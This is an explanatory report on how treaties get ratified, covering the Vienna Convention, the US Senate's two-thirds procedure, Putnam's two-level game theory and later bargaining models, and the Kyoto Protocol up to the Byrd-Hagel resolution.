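# Getting an international agreement ratified: two-level games, arms and climate treaties, and a binding AI agreement

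## How a signed agreement becomes binding

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. For most important treaties, signing does not yet bind a state. The state must first ratify the treaty, meaning that it formally consents to be bound, and in many countries the government may do this only after a legislature has agreed. A government can therefore spend years negotiating a treaty, sign it in public, and then fail to win the approval it needs at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam built a theory around this problem, which the next section explains. The legal procedure comes first because it determines who can refuse, when, and with how many votes, and it would do so for a binding agreement on artificial intelligence just as it has for treaties on weapons and the climate.

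This report refers throughout to two treaties that the United States signed but never ratified. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear test explosions. President Bill Clinton signed it on the day it opened for signature, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998, but neither Clinton nor any later president sent it to the Senate, so the Senate never voted on whether to approve it.

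### What a signature commits a state to

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the international rules on treaties. It lets a head of state, head of government or foreign minister sign for their country without showing any further authority. Anyone else needs a document called "full powers", which one of those three normally issues. One person can therefore decide to sign without involving the legislature.

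Signing a treaty usually commits a state to very little. A few treaties, mostly between two countries, bind on signature alone, but larger ones usually use what the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a practical guide for governments, calls "simple signature". A state that signs in this way signals that it means to take steps towards joining, but it takes on none of the treaty's positive duties. In the meantime, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires it only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". For example, a country that has signed a treaty promising to hand over a warship does not yet have to hand it over, but it may not sink the ship while its parliament is still debating the treaty.

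That duty lasts only until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, and Article 18 does not specify how it must do so. Signing does not oblige a government to ratify a treaty or to ask its legislature for permission to ratify. There is generally no deadline either, so a signed treaty can remain unratified for decades without any state breaking a rule.

### Two acts called ratification

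The word "ratification" is confusing because it refers to two different acts. The first is domestic approval through whatever process the country's constitution requires, such as a vote in parliament or approval by the ruling party. The second is international. The government sends a signed document, the instrument of ratification, to the treaty's depositary, the official or state that keeps the treaty's records. This is often the UN Secretary-General, who was depositary for more than 550 treaties when the handbook appeared. Only the international act binds the state towards other countries, so even a treaty that parliament approves unanimously does not bind the state until the government deposits the instrument. Countries that never signed the treaty can usually join in one step by depositing an instrument of accession, which has the same legal effect.

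The gap between signature and deposit is meant to give governments time to win approval at home and pass the laws they need to carry out the treaty. Only during this period can a domestic refusal keep the state from being bound. Once a treaty is in force for a state, the state cannot use its own law to justify not performing it. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention makes one narrow exception, for a state whose consent violated its own rules about who may conclude treaties. The violation must be manifest, and the rule must be of fundamental importance. The exception does not cover a government that deposits its instrument and then loses a vote on the laws needed to implement the treaty. If it fails to perform as a result, it has breached the treaty.

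### Entry into force and withdrawal

Ratification does not guarantee that a treaty binds anyone, because the treaty must also enter into force. This normally happens once it has the number or list of ratifications specified in its text. If the text is silent, every state that negotiated the treaty must first consent to be bound. The Vienna Convention therefore distinguishes a "contracting state", which has consented to be bound whether or not the treaty is in force, from a "party", which has consented and for which the treaty is in force. A country that ratified the Test Ban Treaty is a contracting state but not a party, because the treaty has never entered into force.

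States that do not want to wait for a treaty to enter into force can agree to apply it provisionally. This commitment is easy to end, since a state need only notify the others that it does not intend to join, unless they have agreed otherwise. Revising a treaty before it enters into force is also awkward, because its amendment clause does not yet apply and the signatories have to negotiate a further agreement to change it.

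Whether a state can leave a treaty depends mostly on the treaty's text. A party may withdraw under the treaty's withdrawal clause, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no such clause, a party is presumed unable to leave unless it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. It must then give at least twelve months' notice. Arms and environmental treaties tend to include a withdrawal clause. The Convention does not specify who within a state must decide to withdraw, so a notice signed by the head of state is sufficient internationally, even if the legislature that approved the treaty does not want to leave it.

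### The American procedure

The US Constitution lets the president make treaties with the "advice and consent" of the Senate, provided that two thirds of the senators present concur. The House of Representatives has no vote on the treaty itself, although it does vote on any law or money needed to carry it out. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a guide by Congress's own research staff, sets out the stages. (Presidents can also make an executive agreement, which, as Mulligan (2018), in *International Law and Agreements*, explains, can bind the country without the Senate's advice and consent; a later section deals with that choice.)

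The president begins by submitting the treaty to the Senate with supporting papers. No rule requires him to do so. If he expects to lose, he can withhold a signed treaty, and the Senate cannot approve or reject it. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, but no president submitted it to the Senate.

A treaty submitted to the Senate goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations. It formally arrives as a secret document, but the Senate usually lifts the secrecy by unanimous consent at the same time. The committee can send the treaty back to the full Senate with a favourable report, an unfavourable report or no recommendation, or it can decline to act. Senate procedure gives the power not to act to the committee as a body, but in practice most of it belongs to the chairman, who sets the agenda. A chairman who schedules neither hearings nor a vote can hold up a treaty for as long as his colleagues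 tolerate the delay.

An ordinary bill dies when the two-year Congress ends, but a treaty stays before the Senate until the Senate disposes of it or agrees to return it to the president. If the committee has not reported the treaty, it stays with the committee from one Congress to the next. If the committee has reported it but the full Senate has not finished with it, it goes back to the committee, which has to report it again. Inaction therefore neither approves a treaty nor formally defeats it. For example, President Richard Nixon sent the Vienna Convention to the Senate in 1971, and the Senate has not given its consent. American officials nevertheless treat much of the Convention as a statement of customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

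If the committee reports the treaty, it goes on the Executive Calendar, the Senate's list of treaties and nominations awaiting action, and has to lie there for a day. The majority leader can then bring it up by unanimous consent or with a motion that senators may not debate, so opponents cannot block the motion with prolonged debate. They can prolong debate on the treaty itself and anything attached to it, and ending that debate over their objection takes a procedure called cloture, which for most business needs three fifths of the Senate. This matters less for a treaty than for a bill, because supporters who have the two thirds a treaty needs already have three fifths. A filibuster can delay them by days but does not raise the number of votes they need.

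In principle, the Senate first considers the treaty's text, article by article if it chooses, and may amend it. Amending the text is drastic because other governments signed the old wording and would have to accept the new one. Senators often agree to skip this stage and go straight to the resolution of ratification, a short text in which the Senate "advises and consents" to ratification. The ratification vote is on this resolution.

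Senators can attach conditions to a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), these include reservations, understandings and declarations, and the Senate can use them to shape a treaty's interpretation and effect. Broadly, a reservation changes what the United States is agreeing to, an understanding records how it reads a clause, and a declaration states a policy or position. Under the Vienna Convention, however, any statement by which a state tries to exclude or modify the legal effect of a provision counts as a reservation, whatever its title. A state may not make a reservation that the treaty prohibits or that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and other parties may object to one. If only a few states negotiated the treaty and each appears to have consented on the condition that all of it would apply to all of them, the reservation needs every party's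 acceptance. A condition added to win a few senators' votes can therefore reopen negotiations with other countries.

The voting rules make such conditions easy to add. Senators can adopt an amendment or a reservation by a simple majority, but the final vote requires two thirds of those present and voting. A bare majority that includes the treaty's opponents can therefore add conditions to the resolution, and the treaty's supporters then need a two-thirds vote to pass it with those conditions attached.

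When all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes to reach two thirds, so 34 senators can block it. In general, a treaty passes if it gets at least twice as many votes in favour as against, which means an opponent's absence affects the result more than a supporter's. A treaty fails at 66 to 34, but if one of the opponents stays away, it passes at 66 to 33. A president who is one vote short can therefore succeed if one opponent either switches sides or is absent.

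A successful Senate vote authorizes the president to ratify the treaty but does not itself ratify it. To do that, the president signs the instrument of ratification and has it exchanged with the other government or deposited. He may decide not to, for instance because he finds the Senate's conditions unacceptable or has changed his mind. After signing a treaty, the president therefore has to act twice more before it becomes binding, first by submitting it to the Senate and then by ratifying it once it has cleared the committee and won the votes of 67 senators.

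### Veto players, and how parliaments differ

George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required to change the status quo. He distinguished institutional veto players, such as a president or a legislative chamber, from partisan ones, the parties whose votes a government needs. He expected change to become harder as the number of veto players grows and their positions move apart. On an American treaty, the president and the Senate are institutional veto players. Tsebelis's scheme leaves out particular individuals, but a committee chairman who can keep a treaty off the agenda comes close to being a third.

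The two-thirds rule makes the Senate a much more demanding veto player than a chamber that decides by simple majority. If the 100 senators were ranked from the most to the least supportive of a treaty, a simple majority would require the president to win over the 51st. The two-thirds rule requires him to win over the 67th, who will normally belong to the other party, since no party has held 67 seats since the 1960s. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) showed that, in voting bodies generally, the set of proposals that can beat the status quo shrinks as the required majority rises, and can be empty if the threshold is high enough. How fast it shrinks depends on how far the decisive voter is from the middle of the chamber.

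The order of moves also matters. Tsebelis showed that a player who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer can choose the version he likes best among those the others would accept. Congress has that advantage in American legislation because it writes the bill and the president can only sign or veto it. With a treaty, the president presents the Senate with a finished text. This gives him some leverage, but the Senate can reduce it by attaching conditions, and he has already had to share the drafting with foreign governments.

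In a parliamentary system where the government has a majority, the same parties usually control the cabinet and the chamber, so parliament's consent adds no separate obstacle. Tsebelis describes such a parliament as "absorbed" because members of the governing parties will generally vote for whatever their parties have accepted in cabinet.

Britain does not require a parliamentary vote. Under the UK Parliament's *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a minister lays the treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days, and the government may ratify it if neither House resolves against it in that time. According to the UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*, the government can still ratify after an objection from the House of Lords if it lays a statement of its reasons. If the elected House of Commons objects, the statement starts another 21 sitting days in which the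 Commons can object again. A government with a working majority in the Commons is unlikely to be blocked by either House.

Britain is a poor guide to parliamentary countries in general, though. An opinion article, PoliticsHome's *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, calls the country an international outlier for giving its parliament so little say. Elsewhere, parliament may have to vote to approve a treaty, and the government relies mainly on its majority, which may not be enough. Each party in a coalition government is normally a veto player, so a junior partner with few seats may be able to stop a treaty in cabinet. An upper house with a veto is another veto player when it has a different majority, as Germany's has had for long periods, and so is a president from the opposing camp. When France had a right-wing majority under the Socialist president François Mitterrand,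 he refused to sign the government's ordinances, and the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws.

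## Working out which agreements could be ratified

The ratification procedure determines who can reject a treaty. During negotiations, a government also needs to know which possible agreements those people would accept. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, proposed a way to work this out, based on a summit at which three governments promised things that none of them had managed to do alone.

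### The Bonn summit of 1978

The leaders of the main Western economies met in Bonn in July 1978, when growth was still weak after the first oil shock. The United States had been urging West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies, which would help the others grow. The Germans and the Japanese replied that careful managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts. They also complained about how much oil America imported. Federal price controls encouraged these imports by keeping the price of American oil low.

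The leaders made an exchange. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of West Germany's national product, Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth in Japan, and President Jimmy Carter committed to freeing domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Unusually for a summit, the governments kept nearly all of these commitments.

Putnam thought the foreign demands made at Bonn succeeded because a faction in each country already wanted the same policies, not because anyone had simply given in. Each faction lacked the support to win at home until the summit let it point to a foreign demand. In Germany, officials in Schmidt's own office, his party and the trade unions wanted a stimulus, but the Finance Ministry, the smaller coalition party and the central bank opposed it. Schmidt acted reluctant in public and, in the phrase of the time,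 "let himself be pushed". In Tokyo, the trade ministry and business groups used American pressure as an argument against the Ministry of Finance. In Washington, the president's economic officials wanted a tougher energy policy and his political aides did not, and American negotiators sometimes invited foreigners to press them harder.

On this reading, foreign pressure was necessary for the policies to change, but it would have achieved little without people inside each government who already agreed with it. Putnam admits that it is hard to establish that the pressure was necessary, since nobody can observe what the three governments would have done without a summit. Bonn is also a single case, which he picked because it went unusually well, and it produced no treaty. Congress went on blocking higher oil prices after the summit, so in April 1979 Carter used administrative action to start lifting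 the controls gradually, which brought American prices up to world levels only by October 1981. The domestic fight that decided whether the United States would keep its word took place mostly within his administration.

### Level I, Level II and the win-set

Putnam therefore uses "ratification" for any domestic decision needed to endorse or carry out an agreement, whether or not anyone votes. He calls bargaining between governments Level I and bargaining within each country over whether to accept the result Level II. A national leader bargains at both levels, and a move that makes sense at one, such as raising energy prices, may be politically damaging at the other.

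The people at the Level II table may be legislators, ministries, interest groups or the public. If trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), ratification has failed. Dictatorships and partial democracies have a Level II too. The Japanese military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty in 1930. Level II can also matter before negotiators reach an agreement. The American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted an arms-for-hostages deal in the 1980s, but the talks collapsed once they became public, before anyone could reject the result.

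One formal rule connects the two levels. Both sides have to ratify the same text, so Level II can only accept or reject it, and any change that the other parties do not accept counts as a rejection. Putnam concedes that Senate reservations strain this rule. Voters therefore compare the agreement with what would happen if it failed (the no-agreement outcome), not with a better agreement some of them would have preferred. The win-set is the set of all Level I agreements that would win the necessary support at Level II in such a yes-or-no vote.

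Larger win-sets make agreement more likely, because an agreement has to lie inside every party's win-set and larger ones are more likely to overlap. But a negotiator whose country would accept almost anything is also easier to pressure into concessions. A negotiator with a small win-set can answer a demand by explaining that it would never be ratified at home, and may get better terms as a result. If the win-set is too small, though, no agreement is possible.

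A simple example shows both effects. Suppose a treaty's strictness can run from 0, meaning no agreement, to 100. The 100 senators have preferred levels of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and each votes for a treaty if it is closer to her preferred level than 0 is. The senator at 34 will accept a treaty at 67, which is 33 points stricter than she would like, because having no agreement would be 34 points too lax. She will not accept 68, which is no closer to her preferred level than 0 is. Each senator will back any treaty below twice her preferred level.

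If approval takes 51 votes, the president needs every senator from 50 upwards, so any treaty below 100 can pass. If it takes 67 votes, he needs every senator from 34 upwards, so only treaties below 68 can pass. Suppose the other country thinks a weak treaty is worthless and will ratify only at 80 or more. Under the 51-vote rule, the negotiators can choose any treaty from 80 to just under 100. Under the 67-vote rule, there is no treaty that both countries would ratify, although a clear majority of senators would vote for one at 80.

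If the other country would settle for 50, agreement is possible under either rule. The negotiators can choose anything from 50 to 100 under the 51-vote rule, but only from 50 to 68 under the 67-vote rule. If they split the difference, they end up at 75 under the first rule and 59 under the second. The supermajority requirement therefore leads to a laxer treaty for the United States, which is a gain for a president who wanted a lax one and a loss for a president who wanted 75.

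### Involuntary defection

Earlier theories of international cooperation mostly dealt with cheating, where a government could keep its promise but chooses not to. Putnam calls this voluntary defection and distinguishes it from involuntary defection, where a government can't keep its promise because ratification failed. For example, during the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a customs rule that raised duties on some imports, but Congress refused to do it. Similarly, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato of Japan could not keep a promise on textiles he had made to President Richard Nixon.

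Fear of losing its reputation can keep a government from cheating, but it doesn't help a president who lacks the votes to ratify. The participants at Bonn seem to have worried much more about whether Carter could deliver on his promise than about whether he was honest. Their agreement contained no safeguards against cheating, and West Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter decided on his. He could have accepted their concessions and done nothing in return, yet hardly anyone in his administration treated the Bonn promise as irrelevant.

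Outsiders cannot always tell whether a government was unable to get an agreement ratified or changed its mind, because a government that changed its mind may prefer to blame its legislature. Even a suspicion that a partner cannot ratify will lead a country to value the partner's promise less and ask for more in return. The country may also exaggerate its doubts to get more.

### Preferences at home and the cost of no agreement

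Putnam argues that the size of a win-set depends on the preferences and coalitions of the people who ratify, the institutions through which they ratify, and the negotiators' strategies. Among preferences, he emphasizes how people view the prospect of no agreement. The less they would lose if the talks failed, the smaller the win-set.

Suppose, in the example, that without a treaty things will get worse than they are now, so that no agreement stands at −20 on the scale. The senator at 34 is now 54 points away from the no-agreement outcome and will accept any treaty below 88. With 67 votes still required, the two countries can agree on anything from 80 to just under 88, where before they could agree on nothing. This happens even though no senator has changed her mind about how strict a treaty should be. Supporters and opponents of a treaty therefore both have good reason to argue about what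 will happen without it.

Putnam thought most Americans lose less from a failed negotiation than people in smaller countries that depend more on trade. He therefore expected the United States to make fewer agreements and to drive harder bargains in those it did make.

Putnam calls an issue homogeneous when everyone at home wants roughly the same thing and people differ only over how much to risk for it. Few Americans, for example, would complain that an arms treaty cut the Soviet arsenal too deeply. On these issues, the more the negotiator wins abroad, the better his chances at home, and domestic division makes agreement harder. On heterogeneous issues, some people think a proposal goes too far and others think it does not go far enough. In 1919, the Treaty of Versailles had American opponents who thought it too harsh on the losing side and others who thought it too lenient. The strictness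 example leaves out people who would reject a treaty as too weak, since every senator in it prefers a weak treaty to none.

Division can help on heterogeneous issues. Putnam illustrates this with an imaginary electorate that has to choose among agreement A, agreement B and no agreement.

| Electorate | Share of voters | Order of preference | Would ratify A? | Would ratify B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
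| Divided | 45% | A, no agreement, B | Yes | No |
| Divided | 45% | B, no agreement, A | No | Yes |
| Divided | 10% | B, A, no agreement | Yes | Yes |
| United | 90% | A, no agreement, B | Yes | No |
| United | 10% | B, A, no agreement | Yes | Yes |

In the divided country, either A or B would beat no agreement by 55 to 45. Both are therefore in the win-set, even though B would beat A in a direct vote. In the united country, everyone would ratify A but only 10 percent would ratify B. A foreign government that insists on B can therefore make a deal only with the divided country. The divided country could lose this advantage by holding its own debate first and instructing its negotiators to accept only B, which would rule out A even though its voters would have ratified it.

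The result depends on the voting rule, however. If ratification requires two thirds, 55 percent is not enough, so the divided country can ratify neither agreement, while the united country can still ratify A. Division widens a government's options only when its factions are large enough to reach the threshold with the help of a few people in the middle. That is much harder under the Senate's rule than in a parliament that decides by simple majority.

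The size of the win-set also depends on who takes part. Groups that stand to gain or lose a lot are the most vocal. When an issue becomes politicized, it often draws in people who are less worried about ending up without an agreement, which shrinks the win-set. Putnam thinks this happened on both sides of the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, and that it partly explains why diplomats like secrecy.

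International negotiations can also create options that are unavailable in domestic politics. Suppose that most American voters oppose higher oil prices, but some of them would accept higher prices in return for more jobs in export industries. If those jobs depend on faster growth in Germany, a purely domestic deal can't provide them, but the president can get them by negotiating with Germany. There may then no longer be a majority against higher oil prices, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage, and it was the core of the bargain at Bonn.

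### Institutions and the negotiators' own tactics

The Senate's two-thirds rule is Putnam's clearest example of an institution that shrinks a win-set. After the American Selling Price affair, foreign governments were wary of trade deals that Congress could change, so in 1974 Congress guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on trade agreements. It also set up committees through which industries could follow the talks and, Putnam suggests, see for themselves what their demands implied. Less formal practices matter too. Strong party discipline widens the range of agreements that a government can expect its own side to support, while the Japanese practice of seeking broad consensus before acting narrows it.

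The same logic makes a government that is strong at home weaker in negotiations abroad. A dictator's diplomats have trouble convincing anyone that domestic opinion forbids a concession. A democracy's diplomats can make that claim more easily, but it also gives their partners reason to fear that the agreement won't be ratified.

A negotiator always wants the other side's win-set to be as large as possible, but he has mixed feelings about his own, since a larger one makes agreement easier and weakens his position. Stirring up the public against the other side shows resolve, but it may leave voters unwilling to accept the eventual compromise. Quietly consulting voters in advance makes ratification easier, but it makes it harder to look immovable abroad. He can enlarge his win-set with side payments, provided that they reach undecided voters, or by relying on his own popularity. Because a popular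 leader can get more agreements ratified, leaders tend to help one another look good at home, and they prefer to deal with a head of government over a lower official.

Pressure from abroad can also change minds. Putnam calls this reverberation. Dieter Hiss, the official who prepared the Bonn summit for West Germany, later wrote that summits change national policy only as far as they shift public opinion and the attitudes of political groups, and that such a shift is often enough to turn a strong minority into a bare majority. Messages from abroad carry more weight between friendly countries, and probably more on economic than on military questions. Foreign pressure can backfire, and is most likely to do so when voters see the country applying it as an adversary.

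Leaders also have their own preferences, which give them a veto. An agreement may be in both countries' win-sets and still fail because one leader dislikes it, or because ratifying it would mean breaking with the supporters who keep that leader in office. Putnam expects leaders to put an agreement forward more readily when doing so will use up little of their political capital. An American president exercises this veto by declining to send a signed treaty to the Senate.

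### Why governments sign agreements that then fail

Putnam points out in a footnote that if negotiators knew the win-sets for certain, they would never put forward an agreement that was going to lose. The basic model therefore doesn't explain why ratification votes are lost. Either the leader had some other reason to sign, as Clinton may have had with the Kyoto Protocol, or someone misjudged what could be ratified.

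Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, turned the two-level game into a formal model and found that the risk to ratification depends on where the uncertainty lies. If it lies only between countries, domestic constraints may or may not give a negotiator more bargaining power, but they do not endanger ratification. If there is incomplete information within a country, ratification is no longer guaranteed, though constrained negotiators can still expect to do better on average than they would without constraints. A government might therefore reasonably accept some risk of defeat at home in return for better terms.

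*Uncertainty and Ratification Failure* (Kibris 2010) studies an executive who does not know what the legislature will accept. In Iida's model, according to Kibris, it is the legislature that is uninformed, because it is unsure what the executives want. In Kibris's model, two executives bargain, and one of them needs the votes of a group of legislators whose preferences that executive does not know. The legislators can say what they want, but only in public, so the foreign executive hears it too. This gives them a reason to misrepresent their preferences, because a group that seems hard to please may get a better deal. Under certain assumptions, the executive learns nothing from what they say, and talking to them does not make a failed ratification any less likely.

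The model gives good reason to discount what legislators announce about a treaty during negotiations, though it covers only one issue and Kibris does not claim that ignorance always leads to defeat.

A vote is better evidence than an announcement, but it is not always good evidence. On March 1, 2003, the Turkish parliament rejected an agreement that would have let 62,000 American troops pass through south-eastern Turkey to invade Iraq from the north. Ships carrying 35,000 of them were already waiting off the coast. Less than a month earlier, the same parliament had voted to let American advance parties modernize ports and airfields. Turkey's chief negotiator later wrote that both governments had wrongly taken the earlier vote as a sign that parliament would approve the deployment.

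Heads of government are often wrong about what they can get ratified at home, according to Evans, whose conclusion Kibris quotes. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, 1993) collects eleven studies of negotiations on subjects that included nuclear disarmament, human rights and trade. The researchers had assumed that leaders would have good information about their own country and poor information about others. Evans found no evidence that leaders' estimates of what their own country would ratify were much better than those of the negotiators on the other side.

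Elections make this harder. In *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, Milner and Rosendorff (1997) modelled trade agreements and found that when an election leaves the executive unsure of the legislature's preferences, ratification is more likely to fail the further apart the two are. In Kibris's reading of the model, the election falls between the negotiation and the vote, so what the executive learned from the old legislature may be of no use. If a treaty takes four years to negotiate, up to two thirds of Senate seats will have come up for election since the talks began.

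### When tied hands help

The idea that a small win-set brings better terms, which political scientists call the Schelling conjecture, is older than the two-level game. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator's power often rests on a visible inability to make concessions, for instance because the legislature has fixed his position by law. He also warned that such constraints could produce deadlock.

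Putnam's main example is the negotiation of the Panama Canal Treaty. The American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable. Carter wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously threaten the treaty's chances in the Senate. Torrijos's weakness also counted in his favour, because the Americans thought delay endangered his position and they could hardly negotiate with a Panama without him. Both sides' domestic troubles therefore figured in the negotiations, but how much either side gained from them is unclear, because nobody knows what the treaty would have contained without the Senate's two-thirds rule.

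Ideally, a negotiator convinces his counterpart that the present offer will certainly pass at home and that one slightly more generous to the other side will not. Putnam calls a win-set with this sharp limit "kinky". Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, to see Schmidt. Carter then discussed his political problems with Schmidt and persuaded him that oil prices could not be freed at once but could be freed by 1981. This tactic assumes that each negotiator knows his own country better than his opponent does. It is undermined by the finding that leaders often misjudge their own politics, because a president who does not know where his limit lies cannot reliably stop just short of it.

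Later formal work has found that the conjecture holds under some conditions and fails under others. Most early models gave only one side a domestic constraint. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) gives both sides one. If one negotiator's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the highly constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither had a constraint, and the other gets a worse one. With incomplete information, this advantage sometimes survives, but the opposite can also happen. In another equilibrium, agreement comes late and both sides end up worse off than if neither had been constrained.

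Milner and Rosendorff argue that the advantage depends on how hawkish the legislature is, which in trade means how protectionist it is. When no election is in prospect, a negotiator can use a hawkish legislature to extract concessions, as long as it is not too hawkish. The strictness example is similar. The Senate's two-thirds rule gets better terms for a president who wants a lax treaty when the other side will accept a strictness of 50, but it leaves him with no treaty when the other side needs 80. When an election is in prospect, a wider gap between the executive and the legislature weakens the executive's bargaining position with the foreign country, contrary to the conjecture.

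Domestic constraints do not reliably help negotiators. *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining* (Mo 1995) examines when a negotiator would choose to give someone at home a veto over the deal. She will not do so if the foreign country is unsure of her preferences and the person with the veto wants something too different from what she wants. *The Logic of Two-Level Games with Endogenous Domestic Coalitions* (Mo 1994) considers a negotiator who has interests of her own and whom only some domestic groups can block. She can still gain from strong domestic groups, because they would demand a lot for their consent and the foreign side therefore has less to gain by holding out.

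Some evidence comes from actual negotiations. Clark, Duchesne and Meunier attribute the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the bargaining power that its unusual institutions give its negotiators. Kim, who studied bargaining within military alliances, found that domestic opposition to cooperating on an issue generally strengthens a state's bargaining position, but that opposition to the leader has no uniform effect. Putnam tended not to distinguish the two. He suggested, for example, that a weak president of Argentina should get better terms from foreign creditors than a secure president of Mexico. Kim's result is a reason to ask whether a leader's opponents dislike the agreement or only the leader.

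Elections can constrain a leader even where there is no ratification vote. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* offers evidence that moderate governments facing a hawkish opposition win more concessions from adversaries, who would rather deal with the moderates than the hawks. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) presents a model in which voters choose between candidates based on how they expect them to behave in future. In this model, hawks may turn down deals that would benefit both countries, and in extreme cases they accept worse terms than doves would.

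Tied hands therefore seem most useful when the limit is real, both sides can see where it lies, and it still leaves the other country something worth having. Both sides can see the Senate's two-thirds rule, but they usually can't tell whether a particular text would get 67 votes until someone counts its likely supporters.

### What the model leaves out

Putnam says that a testable two-level theory must be paired with a theory of domestic politics that explains who has power and what they want. He declined to choose one, and thought that his framework would work with several, from Marxism to the study of interest groups. An analyst therefore can't work out what is in a country's win-set from the model alone. The model explains why the 67th senator matters and what follows if she changes her position, but the analyst has to find out from other sources who she is and what she would accept.

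Without that information, it is easy to explain a failure in several ways, as with the Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles. Kibris treats it as an involuntary defection, because President Woodrow Wilson believed that the Senate would not dare to reject the treaty. Putnam blames Wilson, citing evidence that perhaps 80 percent of the public and of the Senate would have accepted the treaty with certain reservations. Britain and France would have accepted them too, but Wilson told the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." Putnam also suggests that Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the opposition, may have been voting no in the hope of a better text. These explanations can all be partly true, but a president who wanted to avoid Wilson's fate would count the votes earlier under the first, accept the reservations under the second, and convince senators that there will be no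 second offer under the third.

Lodge's supposed strategy is a problem for the idea of a win-set, because it means that a senator may vote against a treaty she prefers to no treaty. In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys objects that most formal models rule this out. They treat every offer as final, though in trade and peace talks a rejection often just reopens the negotiation. The models also usually reduce the talks to a single issue and often assume that each player cares only about its own share of the gains. Humphreys built a model without these restrictions, in which everyone prefers any agreement to none. Earlier models implied that ratifiers would then make no difference, since they would approve whatever came to them. In his model, ratifiers can hold out for something better, and this helps their negotiator in a very general class of cases. The exceptions are extreme cases in which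 the negotiators are very impatient and the stakes are hard to divide.

The model also covers little of what happens within each country after the talks. Yoo and Sethi (2024), in *Group Bargaining*, analyse two countries bargaining over a treaty that creates winners and losers in each. They ask how each country's internal bargaining process affects its power abroad and inequality at home.

Roesch argues in *The Six-Party Talks* that Putnam's account of ratification is underdeveloped. He treats every government as the agent of some domestic principal, the person or group to whom it answers, and lets that principal change over time. If a government wants an agreement that its principal would refuse, it will try to get round the principal, and involuntary defection results when it fails. Roesch applied this to the agreements between the United States and North Korea over the North's nuclear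 weapons between 1994 and 2008. He concluded that changes in who the principals were on both sides, and in what they would accept, were crucial to the fate of several of those agreements. An agreement that lies inside both win-sets when governments sign it can therefore fall outside one of them a few years later.

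## Negotiating when the legislature has stated its conditions: the Kyoto Protocol

In July 1997, five months before the final session in Kyoto, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution describing the kind of climate treaty that the United States should not sign. In December the American delegation agreed to a treaty of that kind, the Kyoto Protocol, and in November 1998 the Clinton administration signed it. The basic two-level model does not explain why a government would agree to a treaty that was already outside its legislature's win-set.

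### The exemption agreed in Berlin

The negotiations grew out of the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate had approved. The convention's Annex I parties were the industrial countries, including the United States, western Europe, Japan and the former Soviet bloc. The other 129 parties, among them China, India, Mexico, Brazil and South Korea, were classed as developing countries. The industrial countries had set a voluntary goal of returning their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and most of them were going to miss it.

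Downie (2013), in *Three Ways to Understand State Actors in International Negotiations*, traced American policy in these years through interviews with officials from the agencies involved. President Clinton promised in April 1993 that the United States would meet the 1990 target. He planned to do so mainly through a tax on the energy content of fuels, which Congress quickly blocked. The only market-based alternative left was emissions trading, in which a government caps total emissions and lets firms buy and sell the right to emit.

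In April 1995 the parties met in Berlin, accepted that voluntary aims were not enough, and gave themselves until 1997 to negotiate a protocol with numerical limits for the industrial countries. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, exempted developing countries from new commitments in that round. It relied on the convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which the industrial countries should act first.

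*Why the United States did not become a party* (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang, 2010) reports that at a House hearing in March 1995, legislators asked for assurances that the United States would not sign a treaty that left out major emitters. The administration accepted the mandate anyway, and many senators felt ignored.

There was little resistance inside the administration. Timothy Wirth, the chief American negotiator, was a former Senate colleague of Vice President Al Gore, and a State Department official told Downie that Gore had protected Wirth's team from the other departments. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) supported the team. The Department of Energy wanted developing countries to accept some form of commitment, but the Treasury and the other economic agencies were only monitoring the talks, because nobody had yet proposed binding limits for the United States. Wirth proposed them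 in July 1996, at a conference in Geneva. Under his proposal, the exemption meant that American firms would face legal limits and their Chinese, Mexican and Korean competitors would not.

### What 95 senators voted for

Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, wrote the Senate's response. According to the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), it was "the sense of the Senate" that the United States should not sign any agreement under the convention, at Kyoto or later, that would do either of two things:

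- set new emission commitments for the industrial countries, unless it also mandated "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce greenhouse gas emissions" for developing countries "within the same compliance period"; or
- "result in serious harm to the economy of the United States".

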